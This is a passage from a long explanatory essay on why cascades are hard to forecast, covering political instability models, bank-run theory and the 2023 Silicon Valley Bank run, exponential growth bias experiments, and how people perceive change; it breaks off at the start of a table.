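That accuracy still produces many false alarms, because instability is rare. Suppose it breaks out in three of 160 countries in a year. A model that correctly classifies 80 per cent of the unstable countries and 80 per cent of the stable ones will usually identify two or three of the outbreaks, but it will also flag about 31 countries where nothing happens. Only about one warning in 14 will be correct. The warnings can still help a government decide where to send more diplomats, but they are a bad basis for predicting that a particular country will collapse.

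The model would also have been little use for East Germany. It forecasts civil wars, state collapse and the loss of democracy, so it does not count a peaceful revolution against a dictatorship as an event. It also rates full autocracies among the safest countries.

In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2017) compared four explanations for peaceful uprisings, based on grievances, modernisation, the resources available to protesters, and political opportunities. Political opportunities predicted uprisings best, including in data that the researchers had not used to fit the models. But when they combined the strongest predictors to forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012, the results were mixed. They concluded that what activists and governments choose to do probably matters more than these slow-moving conditions. Chance and hidden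 thresholds would also produce mixed results, so the test cannot distinguish their effects from those of people's choices.

Newer systems update more often or predict narrower events. ViEWS, developed by researchers at Uppsala University, issues monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Such systems are much better at predicting that an existing war will continue than that one will begin in a peaceful country. The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing over the next year or two. In its tests, about two-thirds of the countries where a mass killing began had been in the top 30. Only one or two begin in a typical year, so nearly all of the 30 are false alarms.

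Short-range forecasts of protest have done better. EMBERS, an automated system that scanned news and social media in Latin America from 2012, issued alerts about a week ahead on average, and roughly seven in ten matched a real event. But it was forecasting demonstrations, which are common in large countries. A similar alert for Leipzig on 9 October 1989 would only have predicted a Monday march that the police already expected.

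## Bank runs and what regulators assumed about their speed

Bank regulators' rules state what share of a bank's deposits they expect to leave during a month of severe stress. Nobody had published a similar official estimate in 1989 of how fast a government would fall once crowds began to march. A bank's records also show how much actually left each day. For Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023, the expected and actual withdrawals differ greatly.

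### Why a sound bank can fail

A bank lets depositors withdraw money at any time but lends most of it out for years. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) that this mismatch can make a run self-fulfilling, even if every loan is good.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 and the bank lends out the whole $10,000. Each $100 of loans pays $150 after two years, but only $100 if the bank calls it in after one. Twenty depositors will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which twenty. The bank promises $105 to anyone who withdraws then. If only those 20 withdraw, the bank pays out $2,100 and keeps $7,900 in loans, which grow to $11,850. The other 80 get about $148 each, so they do better by waiting.

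Suppose all 100 try to withdraw after one year. The bank owes $10,500 but can raise only $10,000. It pays 95 people in full and has $25 left for the other five. Anyone who waited would get nothing, so a depositor who expects everyone else to run should run too, even if she knows the loans are excellent.

Waiting pays less than $105 once 86 others have withdrawn, so each of the 80 patient depositors has a threshold of 86. The model allows either a run or no run and does not predict which will happen. Diamond and Dybvig thought that almost anything that changed people's expectations could start a run, including a run at another bank or even sunspots. If they were right, a forecaster could know everything about a bank's loans and still be unable to tell whether depositors would run. Their remedy was deposit insurance, which makes waiting safe whatever other depositors do.

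### What bad news adds

Thresholds fall when the loans look worse. The table varies only what the loans in the example will pay after two years.

| $100 of loans will pay | A patient depositor gets, if only 20 withdraw | Others who must withdraw before waiting is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $148 | 86 |
| $130 | $128 | 80 |
| $120 | $119 | 72 |
| $110 | $109 | 48 |
| $105 | $104 | None beyond the 20 |

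In the last row, a patient depositor should withdraw no matter what the other patient depositors do. In the rows above it, two outcomes are still possible, and the table alone doesn't show which one will occur.

Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner found a way to choose in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005). They assumed each depositor gets a slightly different and slightly inaccurate impression of the bank's assets. Depositors then run if their impression is worse than some cutoff. Someone whose impression is at the cutoff cannot tell whether other people's are better or worse, so she should treat every number of withdrawals by patient depositors, from none to all, as equally likely. When she averages over those possibilities in the example, waiting and withdrawing are equally good if the loans are expected to pay about $129. Patient depositors all run unnecessarily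 below that figure and wait above it.

Between about $106 and $129, the patient depositors would all be better off if they all waited, but they run anyway. The run is still a panic, though bad news about the loans now determines whether it happens. Economists call these models global games. Runs in them are partly predictable, because a forecaster who watches the assets can see a bank approaching the cutoff. A run on a bank at $131 is still hard to predict, since a small piece of bad news could push the bank below the cutoff.

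### Two days in March

SVB's customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors. While interest rates were near zero, the bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when rates rose. By the end of 2022, its unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, after the stock market closed, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed to raise capital. Late on Thursday morning in California, its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked investors on a conference call to stay calm. Customers withdrew $42 billion within 24 hours, according to FM magazine's *Social media-driven bank runs burden regulators with a bigger problem* (2023). At the close of business on Thursday, the bank had a negative cash balance of about $958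 million.

On Friday morning SVB expected requests for another $100 billion, and California's financial regulator shut it down before most of that money could leave, according to a Senate Banking Committee document. The bank had held about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, so customers had withdrawn or requested more than four-fifths of that in under two days.

The government guaranteed all of SVB's deposits on Sunday evening and reopened the bank on Monday. By 17 March the bank had lost a little over half of its deposits, according to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023* (2026). So customers must have withdrawn roughly a quarter of the deposits after the guarantee, when they no longer had reason to fear a loss. But many customers who had asked for their money on Friday did not take it on Monday.

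The economic historian Jonathan Rose compared SVB with earlier cases in *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). The table uses his figures, and the last column shows the average outflow per business day.

| Bank | Start of run | Deposits insured | Outflow | Duration | Average per business day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days | 4.3% |
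| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 16 days | 0.8% |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 19 days | 0.3% |
| Silvergate | Late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Perhaps 7 days | – |
| SVB | 9 March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more expected | 1 day | 25% |
| Signature | 10 March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more expected | 1 day | 20% |
| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 7 to 14 days | 6–11% |

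By this measure SVB lost deposits about 30 times as fast as Washington Mutual. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because regulators closed SVB at the height of its run, while Washington Mutual's average includes its quieter days. First Republic, for example, lost about 14 per cent of its deposits on the first day of its run and 23 per cent on the next business day, well above its average for the whole run.

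### A month's outflow in a day

After the crisis of 2008, regulators around the world agreed on a rule called the liquidity coverage ratio. It requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of severe stress. To work out how much is enough, the rule assumes that a certain share of each kind of deposit will leave within the 30 days. The American version uses these rates, among others:

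| Kind of deposit | Share assumed to leave in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Stable, fully insured household deposits | 3% |
| Other household deposits | 10% |
| Uninsured accounts that companies use for day-to-day operations | 25% |
| Other uninsured deposits from non-financial companies | 40% |
| Other deposits from financial firms | 100% |

The rule assumes a low outflow rate for operating accounts because a company needs an account from which to pay its staff and suppliers. SVB lost 25 per cent of its deposits on 9 March. Even if every dollar had been in the 40 per cent category, the rule would have assumed an outflow of about $70 billion over a month, and customers withdrew or asked to withdraw twice that in two days. Graham (2026) points out in *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs* that business accounts at the banks that failed in 2023 shrank by 36 to 60 per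 cent in ten days.

The rule's low assumed withdrawal rates cannot have caused SVB's failure, because the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, had exempted banks like SVB from the rule in 2019. The Fed's review estimated that in February 2023 SVB would have been about 17 per cent short of the liquid assets that the full rule required. The rates are planning assumptions for a bad month, so a regulator could have used them while knowing that a worse run was possible. But they show what officials thought a severe run looked like, and SVB's run was much faster.

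The assumption is easier to understand given the runs of 2008. The rule's designers drew on that crisis, when an outflow of 10 per cent in 16 days counted as massive. In terms of the threshold model, they assumed that a round would take as long as it had in 2008.

Regulators had evidence from faster runs that a bank with few insured deposits could lose funding very quickly. Continental Illinois lost 30 per cent of its funding in ten days in 1984, and only 15 per cent of its deposits were insured, so it resembled SVB more than Washington Mutual did. Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, lost about half its deposits four months before SVB failed. This part of the surprise looks more like poor use of available information than hidden information or bad luck, although regulators could not have learned from one run in 1984 that a quarter of a bank's deposits might leave in a day. Michelle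 Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has since accepted that the framework didn't reflect how banks behave under stress, according to GMT8 Press' *Regulators should evaluate the impact of their liquidity rules on lending institutions* (2026).

### A few large depositors

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, published its own staff analysis in May 2026. *Dissecting Depositor Flight* (FDIC, 2026) uses records of individual transactions to track money leaving SVB, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank day by day.

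Depositors with a lot of uninsured money were far more likely to run. At SVB, 94 per cent of deposits were uninsured. Households with fully insured deposits generally stayed, and their balances at SVB grew by nearly half between 7 and 17 March. They had heard the same news and could use the same banking apps, but they knew they would be paid either way, so they behaved much as Diamond and Dybvig predicted insured depositors would.

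The largest depositors were more likely to run than other depositors with the same insurance coverage. American Banker reported that the top 0.5 per cent of depositors held 39 per cent of SVB's deposits. According to Banking Dive, each depositor in this group had at least $49 million in the bank, and 74 per cent of them ran. Many withdrew almost everything from accounts they used to operate their businesses, including some that were probably insured. Customers with a long relationship with the bank were less likely to leave, but this effect was much smaller than the effect of being uninsured or very large.

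When a small number of depositors hold much of a bank's money, it takes few withdrawals to cause a run. Rose notes that Signature lost a fifth of its deposits through only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each. At a bank with mostly small depositors, tens of thousands of people would have to notice the trouble and withdraw their money to cause an outflow that large.

SVB's depositors also knew one another. Many start-ups had the same venture capital investors, who advised them to withdraw, and founders exchanged information during the run. Chwe's model of collective action fits this better than Granovetter's, because in Chwe's model people who can talk to one another may act together without waiting for a few early movers. These ties also make the run harder to classify. If one investor told 50 companies to leave, their withdrawals were partly a single decision rather than a chain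 of 50 separate ones. The withdrawal records show who left and when, but not how many would have stayed if the others had.

Rose considers these connections a better explanation than faster technology. Large companies could already move money electronically in the late 1970s, and an official at the time called Continental's run lightning-fast and electronic. The bank's lobby was calm while staff in the wire room watched the withdrawal orders come in. Online banking and smartphones have mostly sped up withdrawals by households and small businesses, by perhaps a day or two. Since large firms withdrew most of the money in both 1984 and 2023, Rose doubts that smartphones explain the difference between ten days and one. The FDIC's finding that most of the money left by wire supports this, because wires are an old technology.

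### The argument about social media

Many early accounts blamed Twitter. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023) studied more than five million tweets about banks and concluded that depositors who were active on social media had played a central role. The Fed's review that April also named social media as one cause, as American Banker reported in *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?* Bowman shared the general view at the time, arguing in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2023) that traditional worries had started the run but social media had fuelled it.

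By September 2026, Bowman was presenting the opposite conclusion. In *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026), she announced the first results of a review that the Fed had commissioned from Starling, a consulting firm. The Fed wanted a new review because its staff had written the first one quickly and with a limited scope, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Charles River Associates, a firm Starling hired, found no evidence that social media had triggered the run or sped it up. By the firm's count, 96 per cent of the social media activity about the run appeared only after the bank's failure had become inevitable.

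The 96 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most posts about any disaster appear once it is big news, so the same figure would be likely even if a few early posts had frightened the first depositors into leaving. Who read the other 4 per cent matters more. The figure also depends on when the analysts judged that failure had become inevitable, and the Fed hasn't released the full report that would explain how they chose that moment. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren dismissed the report as an attempt to rewrite history to justify deregulation.

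The evidence that Twitter contributed to bank runs also has problems. The tweet study inferred runs largely from falls in banks' share prices, which can happen without depositors leaving. Banks that people discussed a lot on Twitter may also have had customers who would have run anyway. The researchers tried to address this by separating tweets with the bank's stock ticker, which are mostly for investors, from general conversation about the bank. That helps, but it doesn't show that a particular depositor read a tweet and then withdrew.

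Private messages complicate both sides' arguments. The ABA Banking Journal notes that founders and investors also talked on services such as WhatsApp and Slack, which researchers can't easily study. If those conversations started the run, digital communication was essential, but public posts could have come too late to matter.

Current evidence suggests that the makeup of SVB's depositors explains the speed of the run better than Twitter does, though public posts may have added some speed. If social media or banking apps made the difference, regulators should expect faster runs at every bank with uninsured deposits. If the cause was a group of large, connected customers, regulators need to identify other banks with such customers and can assume slower runs at the rest. Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) also warns that AI tools may soon be able to move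 deposits automatically.

### Three thousand runs

A list of famous bank failures has the same defect as a list of fallen governments, because it leaves out the runs that banks survived. Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner filled much of that gap by using language models to search American newspapers from 1863 to 1934 for reports of runs. They summarise the results in Liberty Street Economics' *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. (The exact count has changed between versions of the research. One from January 2026 has 4,049 runs.)

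Only 38 per cent of the runs ended in bank failure. The researchers ranked banks by their capital, their profits and how much they relied on expensive funding. Banks in the weakest tenth failed in 63 per cent of their runs, while those in the strongest tenth almost never did. Strong banks survived by borrowing from other banks, raising money from their owners, temporarily limiting withdrawals, or having a truckload of cash delivered where depositors could see it.

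*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) casts some doubt on the idea that a small shock can push a healthy banking system into collapse. Depositors did run on strong banks, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but these runs rarely caused those banks to fail. A companion review by the same authors, *Bank Failures* (2026), adds that creditors of failed banks recovered little, which suggests that most of the failed banks that had suffered runs were probably already insolvent.

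This is good evidence against the simplest reading of Diamond and Dybvig, in which good and bad banks alike fail in a run. It's less clear that strong banks would still survive a run at today's speeds. Their defences took time, because someone had to examine the books, arrange a loan or drive the cash across town. A sound bank asked for more than four-fifths of its deposits within two days might run out of cash before it could borrow against its assets.

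More recent data also link runs to weakness. *Bank Runs and Failures* summarises a study by Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), who found that 22 American banks suffered runs in March 2023. Most of these banks survived. Weak banks were more likely to suffer runs, as were banks with publicly traded shares. The link to traded shares is consistent with a global game, since a falling share price gives all depositors the same bad news at the same moment.

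### Which bank and which day

According to Bowman's account of the Starling review, Fed staff knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the bank failed. Much less was hidden than in the revolutions Kuran studied, because SVB's uninsured deposits, concentration in one industry and bond losses did not depend on anyone's secret opinions.

Supervisors could not have predicted from any of this that the run would begin on 9 March 2023. The announcement the evening before set it off, and the bank could have made that announcement in another week, or found investors first and announced them at the same time. Even a supervisor who had seen the announcement in advance would have had to guess how the largest depositors would read it and what they would tell one another.

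The difference between these two kinds of forecast can be large. Historically, banks in the weakest tenth were about four times as likely to suffer a run as strong banks, yet their chance of one was still just under 1 per cent a year. A supervisor who predicted a run within twelve months at each of 100 of the weakest banks would have been wrong about 99 times, despite correctly identifying the riskier banks.

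The speed of the run on SVB was easier to foresee than its date. Anyone who knew that 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, and that a few hundred connected customers held much of the money, had reason to expect a run to take days rather than weeks. Without knowing when a run would start, a supervisor could have made the bank raise capital or hold more cash while its customers were still calm. Once reports that examiners at the Fed thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. When a run is unlikely in any given year, examiners who do nothing will usually appear to have been right.

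## How people extrapolate growth that feeds on itself

Once a run or a protest movement has begun, forecasters must judge from early figures where it is heading. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement since the 1970s, mostly with invented price indices, pollution levels and epidemics. People tend to greatly underestimate growth that multiplies, because they judge it roughly as if it added a constant amount each time. Exponential growth bias, as this is called, is the best documented error of judgement that might explain why people underestimate cascades.

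### Measuring the bias

Suppose an index stands at 3 in 1971 and at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. It grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so if nothing interrupts the growth, it will reach about 22,000 in 1980. Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extrapolate series like this in 1975, in one of the first experiments on the subject, and most of the answers were far too low.

A simple formula described the answers well. If the true growth factor is m, people extrapolate as if it were:

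α × m^β

Someone without bias has α = 1 and β = 1. A low β means the person takes little account of how fast the series is growing, while α reflects a general willingness to give large numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar report in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that for most participants β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, and that α was usually 1 or slightly more.

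In the example, a β of 0.20 reduces the growth factor from 2.7 to about 1.22. If α is between 1 and 1.1, the forecast for 1980 is between about 400 and 650. A straight line through the last two figures gives 613, so people's forecasts are about as bad as a linear one. But people don't seem to extrapolate linearly, because when participants forecast one year at a time, they multiplied by the same factor at every step, and that factor was too small.

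Seeing more data can make people underestimate exponential growth more. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven figures from the same curve. Students who saw only 3, 20 and 148 made forecasts about three times as high as those made by students who saw seven figures covering the same range. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they thought people look at the differences between neighbouring figures, which are smaller when there are more figures in the same range. If they are right, someone who follows a movement through daily counts may underestimate its growth more than someone who sees monthly totals.

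People forecast falling series much more accurately than rising ones. When students saw indices that had fallen at a constant rate from 1971 to 1975, the best quarter of them forecast the 1980 values about correctly. Timmers and Wagenaar therefore suggested inverting statistics, for example by reporting the land available per person instead of the population.

Stango and Zinman (2009) later simplified the formula in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*. They in effect set α to 1, so that β alone measures the bias. They found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences between households. Their data came from American surveys that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20 per cent, but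 the true annual rate is about 35 per cent. Most of that error comes from forgetting that the debt shrinks with each payment, so the question is an imperfect test of how people judge compound growth.

### Five days in March 2020

The coronavirus pandemic let researchers study the bias while real case numbers were multiplying. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate the total number of cases in the United States on each day from 17 to 21 March. The average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7 per cent.

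These people overestimated the size of the epidemic on the Tuesday and underestimated it on the Saturday. An observer who asked them about only one of those days would have misjudged whether they tended to be alarmist or complacent.

Because the participants were estimating the recent past, their low answers can't be defended as a sensible expectation that growth would slow down. But they may not have remembered the daily figures, and someone who knows only roughly how many cases there were that week will tend to give similar numbers for every day. The study can't fully separate not knowing the figures from misunderstanding how epidemics grow.

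### Doubling times and deadlines

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told participants the growth rate so that they didn't have to rely on memory. The participants were 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or mathematics. They read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Schonger and Sele told some students that cases grow by 26 per cent a day and others that cases double every three days, which is nearly the same rate. They asked some students how many cases there would be in 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million.

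| Growth described as | Median forecast for day 30 (correct: about 1 million) | Share who forecast too few cases | Median time to reach 1 million (correct: 30 days) | Share who forecast too long a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 67% | 30 days | 21% |

Giving people doubling times instead of growth rates helped, and asking them for a date helped more. Luck may explain some of the success with dates, since "about a month" is a natural guess for someone with no idea. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because when the disease grew more slowly and the correct answer was 80 days, the median answers were 90 days with growth rates and 80 with doubling times.

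Experts' answers about a possible cascade may imply very different speeds depending on whether they are asked "How many people will have joined by June?" or "When will half the population have joined?", even though both questions are about the same curve.

The bias in the students' median answers also differed with the growth rate. At 26 per cent a day, the median of 15,000 corresponds to a β of about 0.39. At 9 per cent a day, the median was 5,000 and the correct answer about 13,000, which corresponds to a β of about 0.63. An alternative formula by Levy and Tasoff, which treats people's forecasts as a mixture of straight-line and exponential growth, doesn't give a constant bias either. The exponential part gets a weight of about 15 per cent at the slower rate and less than 1 per cent at the faster one. A forecaster therefore can't measure the bias once and correct every later forecast by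 the same amount.

People also underestimate the effect of slowing growth. Cutting the daily rate from 26 to 9 per cent would prevent about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median student who was shown growth rates thought it would prevent 8,600. Many gave a number smaller than the difference between their own forecasts for the two rates. If people judge social change in the same way, they will underestimate the effect of anything that makes a movement slightly more or less contagious.

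### Knowing about the bias

Most of the students knew that people make this mistake. Among those who forecast case numbers, 83 per cent of the group given growth rates and 91 per cent of the group given doubling times thought other participants' answers were too low. In the growth-rate group, 90 per cent gave answers that were too low, so at least 73 per cent must have expected the error in others and made it too. Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) compares this to an optical illusion, which persists after the viewer learns about it.

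People are also too confident in their judgements of exponential growth. In an experiment that paid participants for accuracy, Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that they strongly overestimated how good their intuitive judgements were. A forecaster's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the forecast allows for compounding.

Instructions work better when they give people something to calculate. Lammers and colleagues told some participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that cases were doubling every three days. This made their estimates more realistic, though still not accurate. In another study, everyone knew the doubling time and had to forecast 15 days ahead. Participants who first made four intermediate forecasts, three days apart, gave final estimates 173 per cent higher than those who forecast only day 15. Both instructions also increased support for social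 distancing.

Short steps did not help participants in Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 study, probably because they had to work out the growth factor themselves, and taking short steps does not correct a factor that is too small. In Lammers and colleagues' study, each step was exactly one doubling, so participants only had to multiply by two. Someone who knows only the growth rate can estimate the doubling time with the rule of 72, which Schonger and Sele recommend. Dividing 72 by the percentage rate gives the approximate number of periods needed to double, so growth of 9 per cent a month means doubling about every eight months.

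### Graphs and logarithmic scales

Graphs do not reliably help. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, found that people underestimated future coronavirus cases more when they saw past cases in a graph than as numbers. Wagenaar and Sagaria likewise found a much lower β for graphs.

A logarithmic scale only sometimes helps people forecast exponential growth. The scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000, and exponential growth becomes a straight line that people can extend by eye. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to forecast the number of cases on day 30. With logarithmic graphs, forecasts were about right for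 the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31 per cent a day. For the faster ones, logarithmic graphs mostly did no better than ordinary graphs whose axis fitted the data. Forecasts were worst when an ordinary graph had an axis long enough for a much larger outbreak, which made the early growth look flat.

Logarithmic graphs cause errors of their own. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) tested 95 Lithuanian students, about half of them in computer science and half in foreign languages. When asked to read a value off the graph, 86 per cent were right with an ordinary scale but only 42 per cent with a logarithmic one. When forecasting, students underestimated growth on the ordinary scale and overestimated it on the logarithmic one.

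The students then saw two explanatory slides and answered again. On the ordinary scale, where the correct forecast was 640, the computer scientists' average rose from 414 to 615 and the linguists' from 282 to 406. The computer scientists had also underestimated the growth at first, despite their mathematical training, but they seemed to learn more from the lesson. No group answered twice without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the problem again.

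### Three forecasts of the same change

All these remedies push people towards exponential forecasts. Such forecasts are right for money in a savings account and the early days of an epidemic, but social change usually follows an S-curve and slows as it nears a ceiling.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a population has adopted a new product, and that the odds of adoption (adopters divided by everyone else) double every quarter. The odds are 1 to 99, then 2 to 99, then 4 to 99. At first, doubling the odds nearly doubles the share of adopters. Later, each doubling raises the share by a smaller proportion, because fewer people are left to switch.

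Three forecasters see only the figures for the second and third quarters. One draws a straight line through them, another assumes the growth rate will stay constant, and the third assumes the odds will keep growing at the same rate.

| Quarter | Straight line (%) | Constant growth rate (%) | Constant growth in the odds, which is what happens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
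| 3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 29.3 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 11.5 | 57.4 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 13.4 | 113 | 56.4 |
| 9 | 15.3 | 221 | 72.1 |

The linear forecaster underestimates adoption throughout. The exponential forecaster is almost exactly right until the fifth quarter, but is much too high by the seventh and predicts more adopters than there are people by the eighth. Correcting someone's exponential growth bias can therefore lead them to overestimate adoption instead of underestimating it.

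But the linear forecaster's error is more serious. Adoption actually passes 50 per cent about two-thirds of the way from quarter 7 to quarter 8. The exponential forecaster expects this less than one quarter too early, while the linear forecaster expects it almost five years too late. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 6 quarters in reality, 3 in the exponential forecast and 42 in the linear one. For most decisions, the exponential forecast would be far more useful, as long as nobody relied on it past the middle of the curve.

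People who extrapolate in a straight line can also overestimate the speed of change. A forecaster who starts again in quarter 8 and draws a line through the last two figures will predict 108 per cent for quarter 11, when the true figure is 91. Linear extrapolation underestimates a change in its first half and overestimates it in its second, so evidence that people extrapolate this way doesn't by itself show that their forecasts will be too slow.

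The last forecaster is right only because the example sets the ceiling at 100 per cent. If only a third of the population would ever want the product, the early figures could look almost the same, so it is hard to estimate the ceiling from them. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele note that S-curves may describe most growth processes better in the long run. They also warn against teaching students that all growth is either linear or exponential.

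Leipzig's demonstrations in 1989 followed a similar pattern. The reported crowds were 8,000 on 25 September and 25,000 on 2 October. A straight line through these figures gives 93,000 for 30 October, and a constant growth rate gives 2.4 million, several times the population of the city. The reported crowd that day was 300,000. Activists and journalists partly invented the crowd figures, so they are more useful for illustrating the two errors than for testing any model.

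### Cascades without a series to extrapolate

Exponential growth bias can explain a missed cascade only if the forecaster had seen some growth. Most of the East Germans who told pollsters that the revolution had surprised them were recalling what they had expected a year earlier, before the marches began. SVB failed on the second day of its run, so supervisors had no series of figures to extrapolate. The bias can't explain why people fail to foresee the start of a cascade, and it explains little about why they misjudge the speed of one that ends before anyone has measured it twice.

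The CIA's judgement of Iran in August 1978 is a more plausible case, because protests had been growing for months. But it is evidence of the bias only if the agency's analysts knew how fast the protests were growing and still underestimated how much they would grow. The analysts might instead have wrongly expected the army to end the protests.

Someone with no exponential growth bias could still greatly underestimate the speed of a cascade. In the threshold model with a standard deviation of 12.3, participation at round 20 is about 6.8 per cent and is growing by roughly a fiftieth of its current level each round. A forecaster who extended this growth rate perfectly would expect to wait more than 100 rounds for 90 per cent participation. That is closer than the 600 rounds a straight line gives, but the true wait is 16 rounds. The growth rate itself rises as participation leaves the bottleneck,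 until participation more than doubles in a single round. Teaching people about compound interest would not prepare them for this, because compound interest keeps the growth rate fixed.

The experiments also differ greatly from real cascades. Most give people a clean series of numbers or an exact growth rate, and nearly all concern disease or money. Some instructions state that nothing will interrupt the growth. Outside the laboratory, something usually interrupts it, so habitually low answers may be less foolish than they look in an experiment. Even the research on disease is limited. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, planned a systematic review and had found only 11 eligible studies by February 2022.

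None of these experiments asked people to forecast others' decisions to switch from one norm, product or political side to another. *Understanding patterns of accumulation* (2024) comes somewhat closer, since some of its 640 participants answered questions about how views of online music videos accumulate. But a person can watch a video without giving anything up or caring how many others have watched it. The claim that exponential growth bias makes people underestimate social cascades is therefore only an inference. Researchers could test it by showing people the first ten periods of the societies that Andreoni and colleagues studied and asking when, if ever, the other members would choose green. Some of those societies never changed, so the test would also identify people who predict a cascade from every early rise.

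## How people notice change and how they remember it

People living through a social change usually notice isolated signs, such as a few colleagues behaving differently or news of a protest in the next town, rather than a tidy series of numbers. From these signs, they must decide whether anything has really changed. Once they know the outcome, they can learn from it only if they remember what they expected.

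### When a change starts to seem real

The psychologist Ed O'Brien studies the moment when people stop dismissing events as ordinary ups and downs and conclude that something has changed permanently. O'Brien's review of this research, *When Small Signs of Change Add Up*, calls these moments "tipping points", although they occur in one observer's judgement and don't require anything to spread from person to person.

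People decide sooner that something has changed when it gets worse than when it gets better. O'Brien and Nadav Klein found this in ten studies, as Jacobs reports in *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out*. In one study, 239 people read eight scenarios, such as a good athlete beginning to play badly or a poor one beginning to play well, and said how many such performances would convince them that the change would last. On every topic, they wanted less evidence of decline than of improvement.

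In another study, O'Brien and Klein showed 500 people a deliberately ambiguous graph that supposedly tracked the American economy from the 1950s to the 2000s. They told half that it showed gradual improvement and half that it showed gradual decline. Those who heard "decline" were more inclined to see a real trend rather than noise. People judged character in the same way when they read about Barbara, an office worker who sometimes held doors for colleagues and sometimes spread gossip. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* reports that a few bad acts convinced participants she had changed for the worse, but it took many good ones to convince them she had improved.

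It can be reasonable to require less evidence of decline than of improvement. If a figure rises or falls each month purely by chance, it has a one-in-eight chance of falling three times in three months and a one-in-32 chance of rising five times in five months. Someone who announces a decline after three falls but an improvement only after five rises will raise more false alarms about decline, but will also catch real declines sooner. That is sensible for a depositor with uninsured money, who loses far more by staying in a failing bank than by leaving a sound one.

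If the asymmetry extends to cascades, people should take a bank's loss of customers seriously earlier than the spread of a norm they welcome. A government's supporters could also see protests as a real change while its opponents still doubt that the protests will achieve anything. However, the evidence comes from judgments about athletes, colleagues and graphs, which are quite different from these cases.

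Changes in attitude are also harder to notice when nobody changes sides. *Perceiving attitude change* reports experiments in which 2,880 people tended to see a move from opposition to support as a bigger change than an equally large move within one side. Much of the change that leads up to a cascade may be of this kind. A citizen who goes from loathing the opposition to mildly disliking it still supports the government, but in the straight-line version of Kuran's model their threshold falls by as much as it would after an equal shift that made them change sides.

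### How much evidence people need

People also overestimate how much evidence they will need to make up their minds. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reports seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. Typically, one group examined items one at a time and stopped when they reached a verdict, while another group tried a sample and predicted how many items they would need.

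| What people judged | Average amount expected | Average amount used |
|---|---|---|
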